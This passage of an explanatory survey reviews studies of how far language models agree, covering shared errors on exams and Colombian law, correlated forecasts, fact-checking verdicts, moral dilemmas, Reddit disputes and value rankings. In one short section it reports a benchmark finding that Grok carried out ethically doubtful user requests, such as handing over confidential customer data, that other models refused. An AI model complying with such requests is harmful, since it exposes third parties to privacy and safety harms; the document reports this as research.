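| Models | 71 | 349 |
| Questions | 14,042 | 12,032 |
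| Average error agreement | 0.60 | 0.42 |
| Error agreement if models guessed at random | 0.33 | 0.13 |
| Effect of a shared developer | +0.02 | +0.07 |
| Effect of a shared base architecture | no data | +0.08 |
| Effect of both models being one standard deviation more accurate than average | +0.14 | +0.05 |

These are not figures for facts alone. HELM's 57 subjects include abstract algebra and jurisprudence as well as astronomy and US foreign policy, and Hugging Face's 14 are just as mixed. (A later section looks at agreement subject by subject.)

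On HELM, 97.5% of model pairs shared more wrong answers than guessing would produce, and on Hugging Face all of them did. The last three rows of the table come from a regression that estimates how much each characteristic adds to error agreement when the others are held fixed. On HELM, accuracy mattered far more than who built the models. The expected error agreement was 0.60 for two models of average accuracy from different developers, and 0.74 if both were one standard deviation more accurate.

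Kim and colleagues ran the same regression on raw agreement. Two HELM models from different developers gave the same answer to about 69% of the questions if both had average accuracy, and to about 86% if both were one standard deviation more accurate. The models' accuracy and whether they shared a developer together accounted for 87% of the variation in agreement between pairs, so raw agreement on these exams depends mainly on how often models are right, as it does in mathematics.

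Sharing a developer adds surprisingly little to two models' agreement. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, found much the same with 15 newer models on MMLU-Pro, the set of questions that Hugging Face used. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.40 within a family and 0.38 across families. Gorbett and colleagues found a larger gap, 0.36 against 0.26, when they used simple classifiers to read 15 open-weight models' verdicts from their internal activity. Even so, two models from different families both accepted 8.9% of false claims, compared with 9.8% for two models from the same family. Perhaps models from different companies are not very independent, or some questions lead almost any model into the same mistake. Shared architecture matters more on Hugging Face because many of its models are modified versions of the same base model.

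### Why better models share more of their mistakes

Mistakes in the tests may explain some of the effect of accuracy. Suppose 20 of the 1,000 questions in a test have the wrong option marked as correct. Two models that choose the right option every time will be marked wrong on those 20 questions for giving the same answers, so their error agreement will be 100%. Weaker models also make hundreds of real mistakes, so the mismarked questions have less influence on their error agreement.

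In *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds*, Bradley (2024) found seven MMLU-Pro questions on which at least 36 of 37 models chose the same option that was scored as wrong. On six of the seven, the answer key was wrong or more than one option was correct. But faulty keys can't explain most shared errors. All 37 models missed 160 questions, and on those the share of models choosing the most popular wrong option was spread fairly evenly between 23% and 100%.

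Kim and colleagues also suggest that accurate models may favor wrong answers that are close to the truth, which their measure treats the same as any other wrong answer. If a question asks for the year of a treaty signed in 1648, a model that knows some history will choose 1646 over 1815. When two such models are wrong, they will agree more often than two models that know no history, even if they learned their history from different texts.

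Random guessing is therefore too low a baseline for a test with tempting wrong options. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (Tieman and Markou, 2026) uses a higher one. The study covers 38 models from 20 providers on ten tests, and it estimates each pair's expected rate of matching wrong answers from the other 36 models. Tempting options raise that rate, and a pair counts as alike only if it exceeds it. But a misconception that all 38 models picked up from the same web pages would also raise the rate, so the correction removes its effect too. The method can identify unusually similar pairs, but it can't show whether the whole group shares a misconception.

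Tieman and Markou then tried to use text unrelated to the tests to predict which pairs of models would make the same mistakes. They took the models' replies to 100 open-ended chat prompts and measured how much better two models' replies compressed together than apart, after adjusting for length and the characters used. Pairs whose replies differed more on this measure shared fewer wrong answers, though the correlation was modest, averaging −0.22 across the ten tests with accuracy and similarity of meaning held fixed. Choosing groups of five models for their differences on this measure still cut wrong majority answers from 12.7 to 11.4 per 100 questions. Some pairs of models therefore have similarities that carry over from chat to exams, which the wording of the exam options alone couldn't produce.

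### Colombian law

What a country's law says is a matter of fact, even though laws concern what people ought to do. Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, tested 15 models without web access on 305 multiple-choice questions checked by legal experts. The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, got 90.5% right and the worst got 57.7%. All 15 were right on 95 questions (31%), and all were wrong on only five.

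When models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. This figure may not be comparable with the 60% from HELM, even though both tests have four options. Kim and colleagues compared models in pairs, while the 87% may be the share of erring models that chose the most popular wrong option. If so, its chance level is much higher than a third. Two models guessing among three wrong options will match a third of the time and differ otherwise, so the most popular option gets two-thirds of their answers on average. An 87% share would then correspond to an error agreement between pairs of roughly three-quarters, still far above the one-third expected by chance.

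The models' errors overlapped a great deal. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, but a majority vote of all 15 was right on 84.3%, worse than Gemini alone. The models' average accuracy was 75%. If 15 models with that accuracy made independent errors, a majority would be right on about 98% of questions. Part of the shortfall arises because some questions are harder than others, as with the mathematics tests.

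Manrique and colleagues also grouped the models by how often they gave the same answer. The groups matched ability more closely than developer. For example, Claude Opus 4.5 was closer to Gemini 3.1 Pro than to Claude Sonnet 4.5.

Of the five questions that every model missed, two had "both" or "none" as the correct option, which models tend to avoid in favour of something concrete. Another depended on a document that the models didn't have, and another was ambiguous. The last asked when the criminal law's protection of life begins, which Manrique and colleagues classed as contested doctrine, even though the test was built to have one right answer per question.

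### Questions that every model gets wrong

A large group of models will rarely all miss the same multiple-choice question, because at least one is likely to guess correctly. If 52 models guessed at random on a question with four options, the chance that all of them would miss it would be 0.75⁵², or about one in three million.

Chen tested the effect of question format using the science questions in GPQA. In the multiple-choice version, at least one of the 52 models answered each of the 130 questions correctly. Chen then removed the answer options from 79 of these questions and had the models write their own answers. Every model got the same ten questions wrong, or 13% (95% interval 6% to 22%), and average accuracy fell from 66% to 51%. Five language models graded the written answers, so a few of the ten may be grading errors.

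Models usually write their own answers to mathematics problems but pick from a list on factual tests, so comparisons between the two can mislead. In Chen's data, all 67 models missed the same 17 of 330 problems on MATH-500 (5%). Such shared failures were less common on science, but much of that difference could come from the format.

Joint failure also has to be measured directly, because the overlap between pairs of models doesn't determine it. Suppose three models answer four questions. In one case, all three miss question 1, and each also misses a different one of the remaining questions. In another case, A and B miss question 1, A and C miss question 2, B and C miss question 3, and nobody misses question 4. In both cases every model misses two questions and every pair has one miss in common, but all three fail together on one question in the first case and on none in the second. Chen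 proves the general point for any group of three or more models, and reports that on MATH-500 the 67 models failed together about 2.5 times as often as a standard statistical model predicted from the pairwise correlations.

### Forecasts

Forecasting questions concern facts that nobody knows yet. Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, gave 568 yes/no questions from the forecasting site Metaculus to GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, all now old models. The outcomes were already known, but the prompts left them out. A model's error on each question was its probability of yes minus the outcome (1 for yes, 0 for no). The errors correlated at 0.82 for GPT-4o and Claude, 0.75 for GPT-4o and Gemini, and 0.74 for Claude and Gemini, averaging 0.77. Some outcomes had probably leaked into the training text, but removing the 154 questions on which all three models were suspiciously confident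 and correct left the average almost unchanged, at 0.78.

Spiro concludes that the three models work as "a single oracle with noise". The correlation doesn't support this, because every model's error on a question contains the same outcome. Imagine two people who know nothing and toss a coin on each question to decide between 30% and 70%. Half the events happen. Their forecasts are unrelated, with a variance of 0.04 each, but both errors include the outcome, which has a variance of 0.25. The correlation between their errors is

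0.25 ÷ (0.25 + 0.04) = 0.86

This is higher than for any pair of Spiro's models. Real forecasters know something, which lowers the figure, but not by much. If half the events happened, two well-calibrated forecasters about as accurate as these models would have errors correlated at about 0.7, even if their forecasts were unrelated given the outcome. Spiro compares the 0.77 with correlations of 0.1 to 0.3 between human forecasters, but the comparison is fair only if those figures come from the same kind of question and the same calculation.

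On average, all three models overestimated the probability of "yes", Claude by 7 percentage points, GPT-4o by 12 and Gemini by 14. This shared bias is a better sign that the models resemble each other.

### Claims that people want checked

Some factual claims are much easier for models than others. Gorbett and colleagues had their 15 open-weight models judge plain statements, such as whether sixty-one is larger than seventy-two. Of the statements that two models both accepted, fewer than 3% were false. In their TruthfulQA test, which is built around popular misconceptions, two models both accepted 21% of the false claims, even after a correction for the models' tendency to answer "yes".

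*Beyond Benchmarks* (Jordanov, Yordanov and Jordanova, 2026) compares how five systems with web search rated recent claims that users had submitted to the fact-checking company Lenz. People mostly bring fact-checkers claims they are unsure about. The study used Claude Fable 5, GPT-5.6-Sol, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Grok 4.5 and Perplexity's Sonar Deep Research, and each system rated each claim True, Mostly True, Mixed, Mostly False or False. There was no answer key, so the figures measure agreement, not accuracy. Jordanov is chief executive of Lenz, which has a commercial interest in showing that one chatbot's verdict isn't enough. His two co-authors are students.

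All five systems gave the same verdict on 365 of 997 claims, or 37%. On another 40%, the verdicts furthest apart differed by one step on the scale, such as True and Mostly True. On the remaining 23%, they differed by two or more steps, including 34 claims (3% of the total) on which one system answered True and another answered False. Ordinal alpha, which counts small disagreements less than large ones, was 0.77. The systems rated their confidence at 9 or 10 out of 10 in 76% of their answers.

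Agreement varied somewhat by subject:

| Subject | Claims | Not unanimous | Two or more steps apart |
|---|---|---|---|
| History | 164 | 54% | 13% |
| General | 150 | 59% | 24% |
| Science | 156 | 61% | 22% |
| Finance | 53 | 62% | 26% |
| Legal | 62 | 65% | 29% |
| Politics | 173 | 66% | 25% |
| Technology | 58 | 66% | 19% |
| Health | 181 | 75% | 30% |

The systems disagreed more about health than about politics, but only the difference between history and health is large compared with the uncertainty in these figures. Claims about diet or medicine often have some evidence behind them and many exceptions, which leaves room for argument over whether to rate them "Mostly True".

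Agreement depended more on the type of verdict than on the subject. When at least three of the five systems chose True, all five did so 54% of the time. The figure was 51% for False and between 5% and 11% for the three intermediate verdicts. This gap probably reflects, in part, the difference between settled and contested questions, but Jordanov and colleagues sorted the claims by the systems' own verdicts, not by what informed people think, which weakens the comparison. An intermediate verdict also has neighbours on both sides, so a small difference in judgement can break unanimity in either direction, whereas True has a neighbour on only one side.

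Some of the disagreement comes only from how the models use the scale. Gemini rated 60% of the claims True and 7% Mostly True, while Sonar rated 32% True and 28% Mostly True. Given these differences, the two could have given the same rating to at most 59% of claims, however similarly they assessed the evidence. They agreed on 49%, the lowest rate for any pair. Gemini and Grok, whose distributions of ratings were closer, had the highest rate, at 76%. Cohen's kappa, calculated from the published frequencies, is about 0.3 for Gemini and Sonar and 0.6 for Gemini and Grok.

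These figures are close to those for the Reddit quarrels described earlier, where pairs of older models agreed on 63% to 77% of posts, with kappas from 0.32 to 0.62. The two studies used different models and different scales, and a split between True and Mostly True is a milder disagreement than blaming different people. Still, models do not necessarily agree more on a given set of factual questions than on a given set of moral ones.

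A few features of the study could have raised or lowered agreement. Lenz rewrote the users' claims in neutral language, which presumably removed some disagreement over wording. Claude Fable 5 gave no valid answer on 145 claims, so an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, replaced it on those. Each system judged each claim only once, so some of the disagreement may arise because a system doesn't always give the same answer to the same claim. Web search could raise agreement if two systems find and repeat the same article, or lower it if they find different ones.

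*@Grok Is This True?* (Renault, Mosleh and Rand, 2026), an academic study with less control over the conditions, found a similar amount of disagreement. It covers about 1.67 million fact-checking requests that users of the social network X sent to the Grok and Perplexity bots between February and September 2025. The bots agreed on 52.6% of the posts they both rated, and on 13.6% one rated the post true and the other false. They contradicted each other outright a good deal more often than Jordanov's five systems did, even though five systems have more chances to do so. The bots were older than Jordanov's systems, and politics was among the main topics.

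Renault and colleagues also compared the bots with professional fact-checkers on 100 posts. Grok agreed with the fact-checkers' ratings 54.5% of the time and Perplexity 57.7%, while the fact-checkers agreed with one another only 64.0% of the time. If professionals disagree on about a third of such posts, many of the posts are contested in the sense used here, and we shouldn't expect models to be unanimous about them.

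### How equal scores can hide different answers

Leading models often have similar benchmark scores, but they can still give different answers, because a score is only the share of questions a model answered correctly and doesn't show which ones. If two models both have accuracy a, they can disagree on anywhere from none of the questions to 2(1 − a) of them. The maximum is 10% at 95% accuracy and 60% at 70% accuracy.

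Yang and Wang (2026), in *Benchmark Illusion*, measured where real models fall in this range. Among models that scored above 60%, pairs disagreed on 16% to 38% of MMLU-Pro questions and 17% to 32% of GPQA questions. The models always gave their most probable answer, so random sampling didn't cause these disagreements.

These numbers are consistent with the finding that models share their errors. If two models each scored 70% on ten-option questions and their errors were independent, both would be right on 49% of the questions and they would give the same wrong answer on another 1%, so they would disagree on half. The models actually disagreed on 16% to 38%, so their right and wrong answers overlap more than independence would produce.

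Models have more room to differ outside benchmarks. An exam question has one option that its author considers right, but judging a claim such as "coffee is good for the heart" requires deciding how strong the evidence must be and how many exceptions to allow. Two models could draw on the same studies and score the same on every medical exam, yet one could rate the claim True and the other Mixed.

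The differences can matter a lot to someone who uses a model to collect facts. Yang and Wang simulated a study of a drug's side effects in which an automated reader decides from each patient's notes whether a side effect occurred. Two readers were almost equally accurate, at 93.6% and 93.8%, but the first tended to miss side effects in patients who took the drug and the second in patients who didn't. The drug's true effect on the risk was 1.0 on the scale of the analysis, but the study would have estimated it at 0.37 with the first reader and 1.43 with the second.

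## How much do models agree on moral dilemmas?

On short moral questions with two possible answers, leading models from late 2025 and early 2026 agreed about 90% of the time. Pairs of systems rating factual claims agreed only 49% to 76% of the time, but they had five ratings to choose from, which makes agreement harder. Models agree less about long stories with several possible verdicts. They agree on some questions that divide people, so high agreement doesn't mean the questions were easy.

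### Clear and ambiguous scenarios

In *Evaluating the Moral Beliefs Encoded in LLMs*, Scherrer, Shi and colleagues (2023) sorted 1,367 moral scenarios into clear and ambiguous ones, then gave them to 28 models from seven companies. The models are all long out of date (GPT-4 was among the newest), but the design is still useful.

Each scenario describes a situation and offers two actions. In the 687 low-ambiguity scenarios, one action is clearly better. For example, a driver can wait for a pedestrian to cross, or accelerate and hit them. In the 680 high-ambiguity scenarios, there is a reason against each action. In one, a terminally ill mother in constant pain asks her child to help end her life, and the child can help or refuse.

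GPT-4 drafted the clear scenarios, and the researchers dropped any that a majority of three human annotators found ambiguous. For the ambiguous scenarios, the researchers wrote 100 themselves, had another OpenAI model write more in the same style, and removed duplicates and incoherent ones. The label "ambiguous" therefore reflects the researchers' intent, and people may split much more evenly on some of these scenarios than on others.

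A model's answer can depend on which option comes first, so Scherrer and colleagues presented each scenario in six forms, using three wordings with the two actions in both orders. They drew five answers per form for the clear scenarios and ten for the ambiguous ones, then used a set of rules to match the replies to the two actions. A model's score for an action is the share of its answers that chose that action, averaged over the six forms. A model that always picks the first option therefore scores 50% for each action, even though its choice is the same every time it is given a particular form.

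On the clear scenarios, most of the 28 models strongly favoured the action that the annotators preferred. The main exceptions were the smallest models. In some of these scenarios, at least seven models strongly preferred the worse action. These often involved sport or games, for example faking a foul in basketball or dealing oneself better cards from the bottom of the deck.

On the ambiguous scenarios, most models were close to undecided. Seven had clear preferences, with an average split of roughly 80 to 20. Two models that both lean 80 to 20 towards the same action will match on 68% of single answers (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2), so models that share a preference of this strength will still often give different answers.

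To get round this, Scherrer and colleagues correlated the models' leanings over the ambiguous scenarios, using only models that were both decided and consistent across the six forms. GPT-4, two versions of Claude and Google's PaLM 2 formed a group in which every pair had a correlation of at least 0.75. None of the four had a correlation above 0.28 with any model in a second group, which contained the open-source models and two from the company AI21. All four strongly preferred to refuse the dying mother's request, to continue a revolution against an oppressive regime, and to tell a colleague that someone else had taken credit for their work. People probably disagree less about telling the colleague than about refusing the mother's request.

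Models from three competing companies therefore already had similar leanings on contested questions in 2023. The researchers suspected that training on human preferences caused the similarity. A later section discusses this possibility.

### Five models and 100 scenarios

*How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?* (Madur, 2026) tested much newer models: Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.5, Gemini 3 Flash, DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3.5-397B. Madur, an independent researcher, wrote 100 scenarios in English. Fifteen are trolley problems and similar cases, in which saving some people means letting others die or killing them. Another 25 concern themes such as loyalty, authority and sanctity, and ten concern current policy. The remaining 50 consist of ten cases in two wordings each and ten cases in three versions each, which change a detail such as a person's age, race or income, so there are about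 70 distinct cases in total.

Each model judged each scenario three times, saying whether an act was permissible, and the majority counted as its verdict. All five models gave the same verdict on 79 scenarios. On the other 21, an average of 5.4 of the ten possible pairs of models matched. Raw agreement was therefore about 90%:

(79 × 10 + 21 × 5.4) ÷ (100 × 10) = 0.90

Krippendorff's alpha was 0.78, with a 95% interval from 0.70 to 0.86. An alpha this high means the models weren't agreeing just by calling everything permissible.

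On the 21 disputed scenarios alone, alpha was 0.08, which Madur describes as near chance. This figure is partly built in, because Madur made the split afterwards from the models' own answers. If five models aren't unanimous, they must divide four to one, which leaves six matching pairs out of ten, or three to two, which leaves four. Once the unanimous scenarios are gone, raw agreement can't exceed 60%. Expected disagreement for 105 verdicts (five models on 21 scenarios) is at most 0.505, so the highest alpha that any such set could have is

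α = 1 − 0.40/0.505 = 0.21

Suppose instead that five people toss coins to decide every scenario, and someone then removes the unanimous ones. Of the rest, a third will split four to one and two-thirds three to two, which gives an alpha of about −0.06. Madur's 0.08 is about halfway between this and the maximum. An average of 5.4 matching pairs per scenario also means that 15 of the 21 disputed scenarios had a single dissenter and only six split three to two. The models did disagree on these scenarios, but less than the low alpha makes it seem.

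Madur lists the individual votes for 13 of the disputed scenarios. These are some of them:

| Is it permissible? | Claude | GPT | Gemini | DeepSeek | Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pushing a stranger off a footbridge to stop a trolley | No | No | Yes | No | No |
| The "loop" version of the trolley problem | No | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| The self-driving car dilemma | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
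| Animal research | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Consensual cannibalism | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Desecrating a flag | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Trade in body parts | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No |

In nine of the 13 cases, one model disagreed with the other four. Each of the five models did this at least once, so no single model was responsible for the disagreement.

All five models gave the same verdict on nine of Madur's ten policy dilemmas, including those on editing the genes of embryos, autonomous weapons, predictive policing and encryption backdoors, all of which informed people argue about. Madur's discussion mentions several of these among the disputed cases, but the full list of 21 disputed scenarios contains only one policy dilemma, about an AI company choosing between safety and speed. The 79 unanimous scenarios are therefore not all questions that people consider settled.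 Madur collected no human answers that could identify which questions are settled and which are contested.

### What reasoning changed

Madur mainly studied reasoning mode, in which a model writes out intermediate steps before it answers. Across all 100 scenarios, reasoning mode barely changed agreement, with an alpha of 0.79 compared with 0.78 without it. On the 21 disputed scenarios, matching pairs rose from 5.4 to 6.7 out of ten. Agreement rose on ten of those 21 scenarios, fell on four and stayed the same on seven.

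This result is uncertain. Alpha on the disputed scenarios rose from 0.08 to 0.23, but the 95% interval for the change runs from −0.05 to 0.36. A test on the matching pairs gave p = 0.026, which Madur acknowledges would not be significant after correcting for the roughly 20 comparisons in the study.

Regression to the mean could also produce some of the improvement. Madur picked the 21 scenarios because the models disagreed on them without reasoning. If a few of those disagreements were flukes, they would tend to disappear on a second run, with or without reasoning. Random variation should also break the agreement on some unanimous scenarios, and four of the 79 had one dissenting model in reasoning mode. Comparing two runs without reasoning would show how much change to expect from repetition alone.

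The developers' reasoning modes aren't equivalent either. Claude used an average of 33 reasoning tokens per answer, and Qwen used 2,639. Reasoning changed 1% of Claude's verdicts and 9% of Qwen's, but the amount of reasoning doesn't fully explain this difference, since Gemini used 532 tokens and also changed only 1% of its verdicts.

### Quarrels from Reddit

Real quarrels are more detailed than trolley problems, and often several people are to blame. Sachdeva and van Nuenen (2025), in *Normative Evaluation of Large Language Models with Everyday Moral Dilemmas*, gave seven models 10,826 posts from the Reddit forum described earlier. The models were GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Claude Haiku, Google's PaLM 2, and small open models from Meta, Mistral and Google. Each model chose one of five verdicts: the writer is at fault, the other party is, both are, nobody is, or the post doesn't give enough information.

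In one post, a woman refuses to go into a shop to buy emergency contraception for her 18-year-old sister, who is too anxious to ask for it. The seven models gave four different verdicts, although most of them described the same conflict between supporting the sister and encouraging her to cope alone. The top Reddit comment blamed the woman because of what a pregnancy would do to her sister's life, which most of the models overlooked.

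Alphas between pairs of models ranged from −0.64 to 0.33 overall, and from 0.13 to 0.33 among the four commercial models. *Language Model Moral Competence*, MINT Research's review of this literature, gives the highest alpha between models as 0.34, but that figure is GPT-4's agreement with Reddit's verdicts.

The negative values arise largely because the models used the labels at very different rates. Claude Haiku blamed the other party in 87% of posts, while Mistral's model did so in only 8% and most often answered that nobody or everybody was at fault. Given these rates, the two could have matched on at most 19% of posts, no matter how similarly they interpreted them.

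Their alpha of −0.64 is still too low to be explained this way. If alpha counted only exact matches, it could not fall below about −0.45 with these frequencies, even if the two models never agreed. The calculation probably treated the five verdicts as points on a scale, although they have no natural order, so these alphas are hard to compare with Madur's or those from other studies.

Two other findings don't depend on that calculation. On most posts, three to five of the seven models agreed. When more models chose one of the two most common verdicts, blaming the writer or blaming the other party, a larger share of Reddit commenters had chosen it too. Models therefore tend to agree on the posts that people agree on, a pattern that a later section examines as a possible cause of agreement.

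Some models also answered more consistently than others. Over repeated runs, alpha was 0.89 for Claude Haiku and 0.85 for GPT-4, but only 0.37 for Llama 2. Random variation could explain much of Llama 2's disagreement with other models, but not why Claude Haiku and GPT-4, which were both consistent, had an alpha of only 0.27 with each other.

In the same two researchers' later study of four newer models, pairs of models agreed on 63% to 77% of posts. Qwen agreed least with the others, with kappas between 0.32 and 0.44.

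Van Nuenen and Sachdeva also searched the written reasoning of three models for places where a model checked or reconsidered its conclusion. This happened in 46% of the texts. When one model did it on a post, the others did too 85% of the time. The models agreed 25% of the time on the posts with the most re-checking, compared with 82% on the posts with the least. The same quarrels are thus difficult for models from different companies, even when their verdicts differ.

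### When the wording or format changes

Some verdicts are much less stable than others. Across all of Van Nuenen and Sachdeva's edits to the posts, models changed only 9% of the verdicts that blamed the other party, but 54% of those that blamed nobody and 51% of those that blamed everybody. Fact-checking systems were also unanimous far more often about True and False than about the ratings in between. Agreement on a set of disputes therefore depends on how many have one party clearly at fault.

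Changing the point of view changed 24% of verdicts, but average agreement between pairs of models rose by about one percentage point, from 71%. If the changed verdicts had been spread over the posts at random, independently in each model, agreement would have dropped to 57% or lower.

The models may be reacting to the new wording in the same way. In one post, a man asks whether he was wrong to question his girlfriend's decision to drink caffeinated tea, which tends to make her anxious. Three of the four models answered that nobody was at fault. When the researchers replaced his closing question with a statement that he didn't think he had done anything wrong, three of the four answered that he was at fault.

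The changes may also fall mostly on posts where the models already disagreed, so a model that changes its verdict would often join the majority. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva favour this explanation. On the posts where at least one model changed its verdict, agreement between pairs rose by 1.8 points.

The format of the request affects verdicts about as much as the point of view does. Asking for the explanation before the verdict changed 23% of verdicts on the original posts. Moving the same instructions into the system prompt, a separate message developers use to set a model's task, also changed 23%, though it affected GPT-4.1 (39%) far more than Claude (11%).

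A model tested in two formats therefore agrees with itself about 77% of the time, no more often than the closest pair of different models agree in a single format. The comparison is slightly unfair, because the researchers tested formats on 100 posts chosen to contain equal numbers of four of the verdicts, including the unstable ones. Even so, a figure such as "71% agreement on moral quarrels" depends on the question format as well as the models. Someone who tests GPT in one format and Claude in another will find less agreement than if both were tested in the same format, and could easily mistake the effect of the format for moral disagreement.

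Letting the models reason first didn't solve this problem. Four reasoning models changed 19% of their verdicts when the format changed.

Short dilemmas seem to be more stable, at least with recent models. In Madur's ten reworded cases, every model gave matching verdicts on nine or all ten. Older models did worse. MINT Research reports that Yuan and colleagues gave 20 models 1,730 dilemmas in which both options were defensible, and that leading models agreed with themselves only 60% to 80% of the time across different wordings. Those models nevertheless had strong common preferences, such as choosing truth over loyalty 93% of the time. (Such rankings of values are the subject of the next section.)

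### Same verdict, different reasons

Two models can both condemn an act, one because it hurt someone and the other because it broke a promise. *Agreement Is Not Alignment* (Machidon, Centa Strahovnik and colleagues, 2026) compared both verdicts and reasons, using 500 items from ETHICS, an older collection of short moral questions. The items covered five subjects, with 100 on each: everyday wrongs, duties and excuses, justice, overall welfare, and character. Three people judged each item, as did Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro, ChatGPT 5.2 and four smaller open models. For the first three subjects, the people and models also picked reasons from a fixed list.

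The three leading models agreed with one another slightly more than the human annotators did on the same questions. The models agreed 91% of the time, with a Fleiss' kappa (a version of kappa for more than two raters) of 0.82. The annotators agreed 88% of the time, with a kappa of 0.76.

People agree less on other moral questions. In *Moral Safety in LLMs* (2026), three annotators decided what someone should do in 100 everyday dilemmas. Pairs of annotators agreed on about two-thirds of the decisions, with kappas mostly between 0.30 and 0.38. They agreed much more about what would be good for the person described, with a kappa of 0.92. Most ETHICS items must be more settled than these dilemmas, which helps explain why both people and models agreed so often on ETHICS.

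When respondents could cite several principles as reasons, Machidon and colleagues measured overlap as the number of principles both respondents named divided by the number that at least one named. For example, if one cites harm and disrespect and the other cites harm and dishonesty, the overlap is one-third. When respondents had to pick a single reason, the researchers measured how often they picked the same one.

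| Reasons | Between people | Between leading models | Between people and models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Principles behind everyday wrongs (overlap) | 0.42 | 0.69 | 0.35 |
| Principles behind duties and excuses (overlap) | 0.27 | 0.48 | 0.24 |
| What is wrong or right with an excuse (same choice) | 63% | 77% | 54% |
| Ground for a judgment about justice (same choice) | 73% | 76% | 65% |

The last column includes the smaller open models.

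In every row, the leading models agreed with one another more than people did, although the difference on justice is small. The divergence in the title is between people and models. Among themselves, models from three companies gave the same verdicts and tended to cite the same reasons. Their reasons matched less often than their verdicts, partly because there were only two verdicts to choose from and more than two reasons.

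People and models could reject the same excuse for different reasons. In one item, someone asks, "Aren't you supposed to pay with cash at the toll booth?" and is told that the car is stolen. All three people and all the models rejected this excuse, but two of the people called it irrelevant to the duty to pay, while every model called it morally wrong. Across all the items about duties, people most often chose "irrelevant" (38%), while the leading models most often chose "morally wrong" (57%).

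Machidon and colleagues interpret this as the models reacting to how morally charged a situation is and losing track of how the excuse relates to the duty. But the models may have understood the form differently. Stealing a car is morally wrong, so a respondent who thought the question was about the theft would tick that box without disagreeing with other respondents about tolls. The researchers also point out that the reason a model ticks may not be what produced its verdict.

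Unlike these models, Madur's disagreed a good deal about their reasons, though they gave the same verdicts about 90% of the time. Each model had to label its answers with an ethical theory. Gemini labelled about 59% of its answers utilitarian (based on the act's consequences), while GPT-5.5 labelled only about 30% utilitarian and more than 40% deontological (based on duties or rights).

These labels are less stable than the verdicts. Turning on reasoning changed the label on 9% to 19% of scenarios, depending on the model, and the verdict on 1% to 9%. Many acts are wrong under either theory, so two models can choose different labels and still agree on what to do. The theories conflict in the footbridge case, where Gemini, the most utilitarian model by its own labels, was the only one that would push the stranger.

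### Where model families lean in different directions

If models from different companies or countries had different moral outlooks, their disagreements should follow a pattern. *The Morality of Probability* (O'Doherty, Weinrauch and colleagues, 2025) looked for one by comparing four American models (GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3-mini and Microsoft's Phi-4) with two Chinese ones (DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1). The researchers had Claude 3.5 Sonnet generate 18 dilemmas on subjects such as health, climate and national security, and wrote each at three lengths. Every dilemma had five possible outcomes, each representing one approach to ethics: utilitarian, deontological, virtue (good character), care (relationships and empathy) or libertarian (property and freedom from interference). The models ranked the outcomes and scored them from 0 to 100.

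All six models rated the care and virtue outcomes as the most moral and gave the libertarian ones low ratings. The developer's country made no difference to this broad ordering. It's less clear that the models were responding to the ethical theories. Each dilemma represents each theory with a single outcome, and a libertarian outcome can easily sound harsh beside an empathetic one. With only 18 dilemmas, a few unattractive outcomes could affect the ranking a good deal. O'Doherty and colleagues also tested models from only three developers, and DeepSeek was the only Chinese one.

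Madur's votes contain a small hint of a difference between American and Chinese models. Claude, GPT and Gemini said "permissible" on desecrating a flag and on trade in body parts, while DeepSeek and Qwen said "not permissible". But in the two other listed scenarios that split three to two, Gemini sided with DeepSeek and Qwen against Claude and GPT. Two scenarios out of 100 are too few to establish a pattern, though a national difference on these two topics is plausible.

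Models from different companies differ more visibly in what they will do. Philosophy Bench, a test by Benedict Brady, gives models 100 scenarios in which a user wants something ethically doubtful. In one, a vice president of sales demands confidential customer data before a deadline. In another, a doctor wants to bypass a cancer study's protocol to enrol a minor. Three models (Claude Opus 4.7, GPT 5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro) classify each response by majority vote as following duties or aiming at the best outcome.

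According to The Decoder's *Same prompt, different morals*, recent Claude models were the most duty-bound. Opus 4.7 complied with only 24% of requests that would break a duty. It stood out most on honesty and would refuse a task rather than lie. xAI's Grok 4.2 was the most outcome-oriented and carried out requests that the others refused. The GPT-5 models mostly avoided moral language and deferred to what the user wanted.

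These differences may not be differences in moral judgment. A model that obeys every user will seem to care about outcomes when a request breaks a rule, regardless of how it would judge the request. The Decoder reports that Grok gave little thought to the ethics of such requests, which sounds more like obedience than consequentialism. Grok and Claude might well give the same answer if asked whether the sales executive acted wrongly. Madur's models had to judge an act, while Brady's had to decide whether to help with one, so high agreement in the first study is compatible with large differences in the second.

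Anthropic reports that Claude models favour "ethical responsibility" where OpenAI's favour efficiency, but it found this in scenarios it had picked because leading models disagreed on them most. Choosing cases this way guarantees some disagreement, as with Madur's 21 scenarios, and so can produce a low alpha, but it doesn't automatically produce a consistent difference between companies.

A company's instructions can also shift a model's moral leanings. Brady added system prompts that told the models to favour duties or outcomes. Gemini 3.1 Pro changed the most, and it refused more requests with either prompt. According to The Decoder, telling models to think in terms of duties made them much more sceptical, across all the model families, of arguments that the end justifies the means. Telling them to favour outcomes had a weaker effect. Two businesses that build on the same Gemini model could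 therefore have assistants that give different answers about the customer data.

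## Do models share broader values and world views?

Researchers study how a model weighs one kind of good against another, such as a human life against a large sum of money, by having it choose between many pairs of outcomes and calculating a ranking from its choices. Verdicts on separate dilemmas don't reveal these trade-offs. In 2025, researchers found that the rankings of more capable models were more alike than those of weaker ones. In later experiments, the broad order was stable, with lives above money and money above debt, but much of the detail depended on how researchers asked the questions.

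### From choices to scores

In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) compiled 500 outcomes, such as "You receive a pet parrot" and "AIs gain the legal right to own property". They gave a model two outcomes at a time, in both orders, and asked which state of the world it would prefer. There are 124,750 possible pairs, so a program picked those likely to be most informative.

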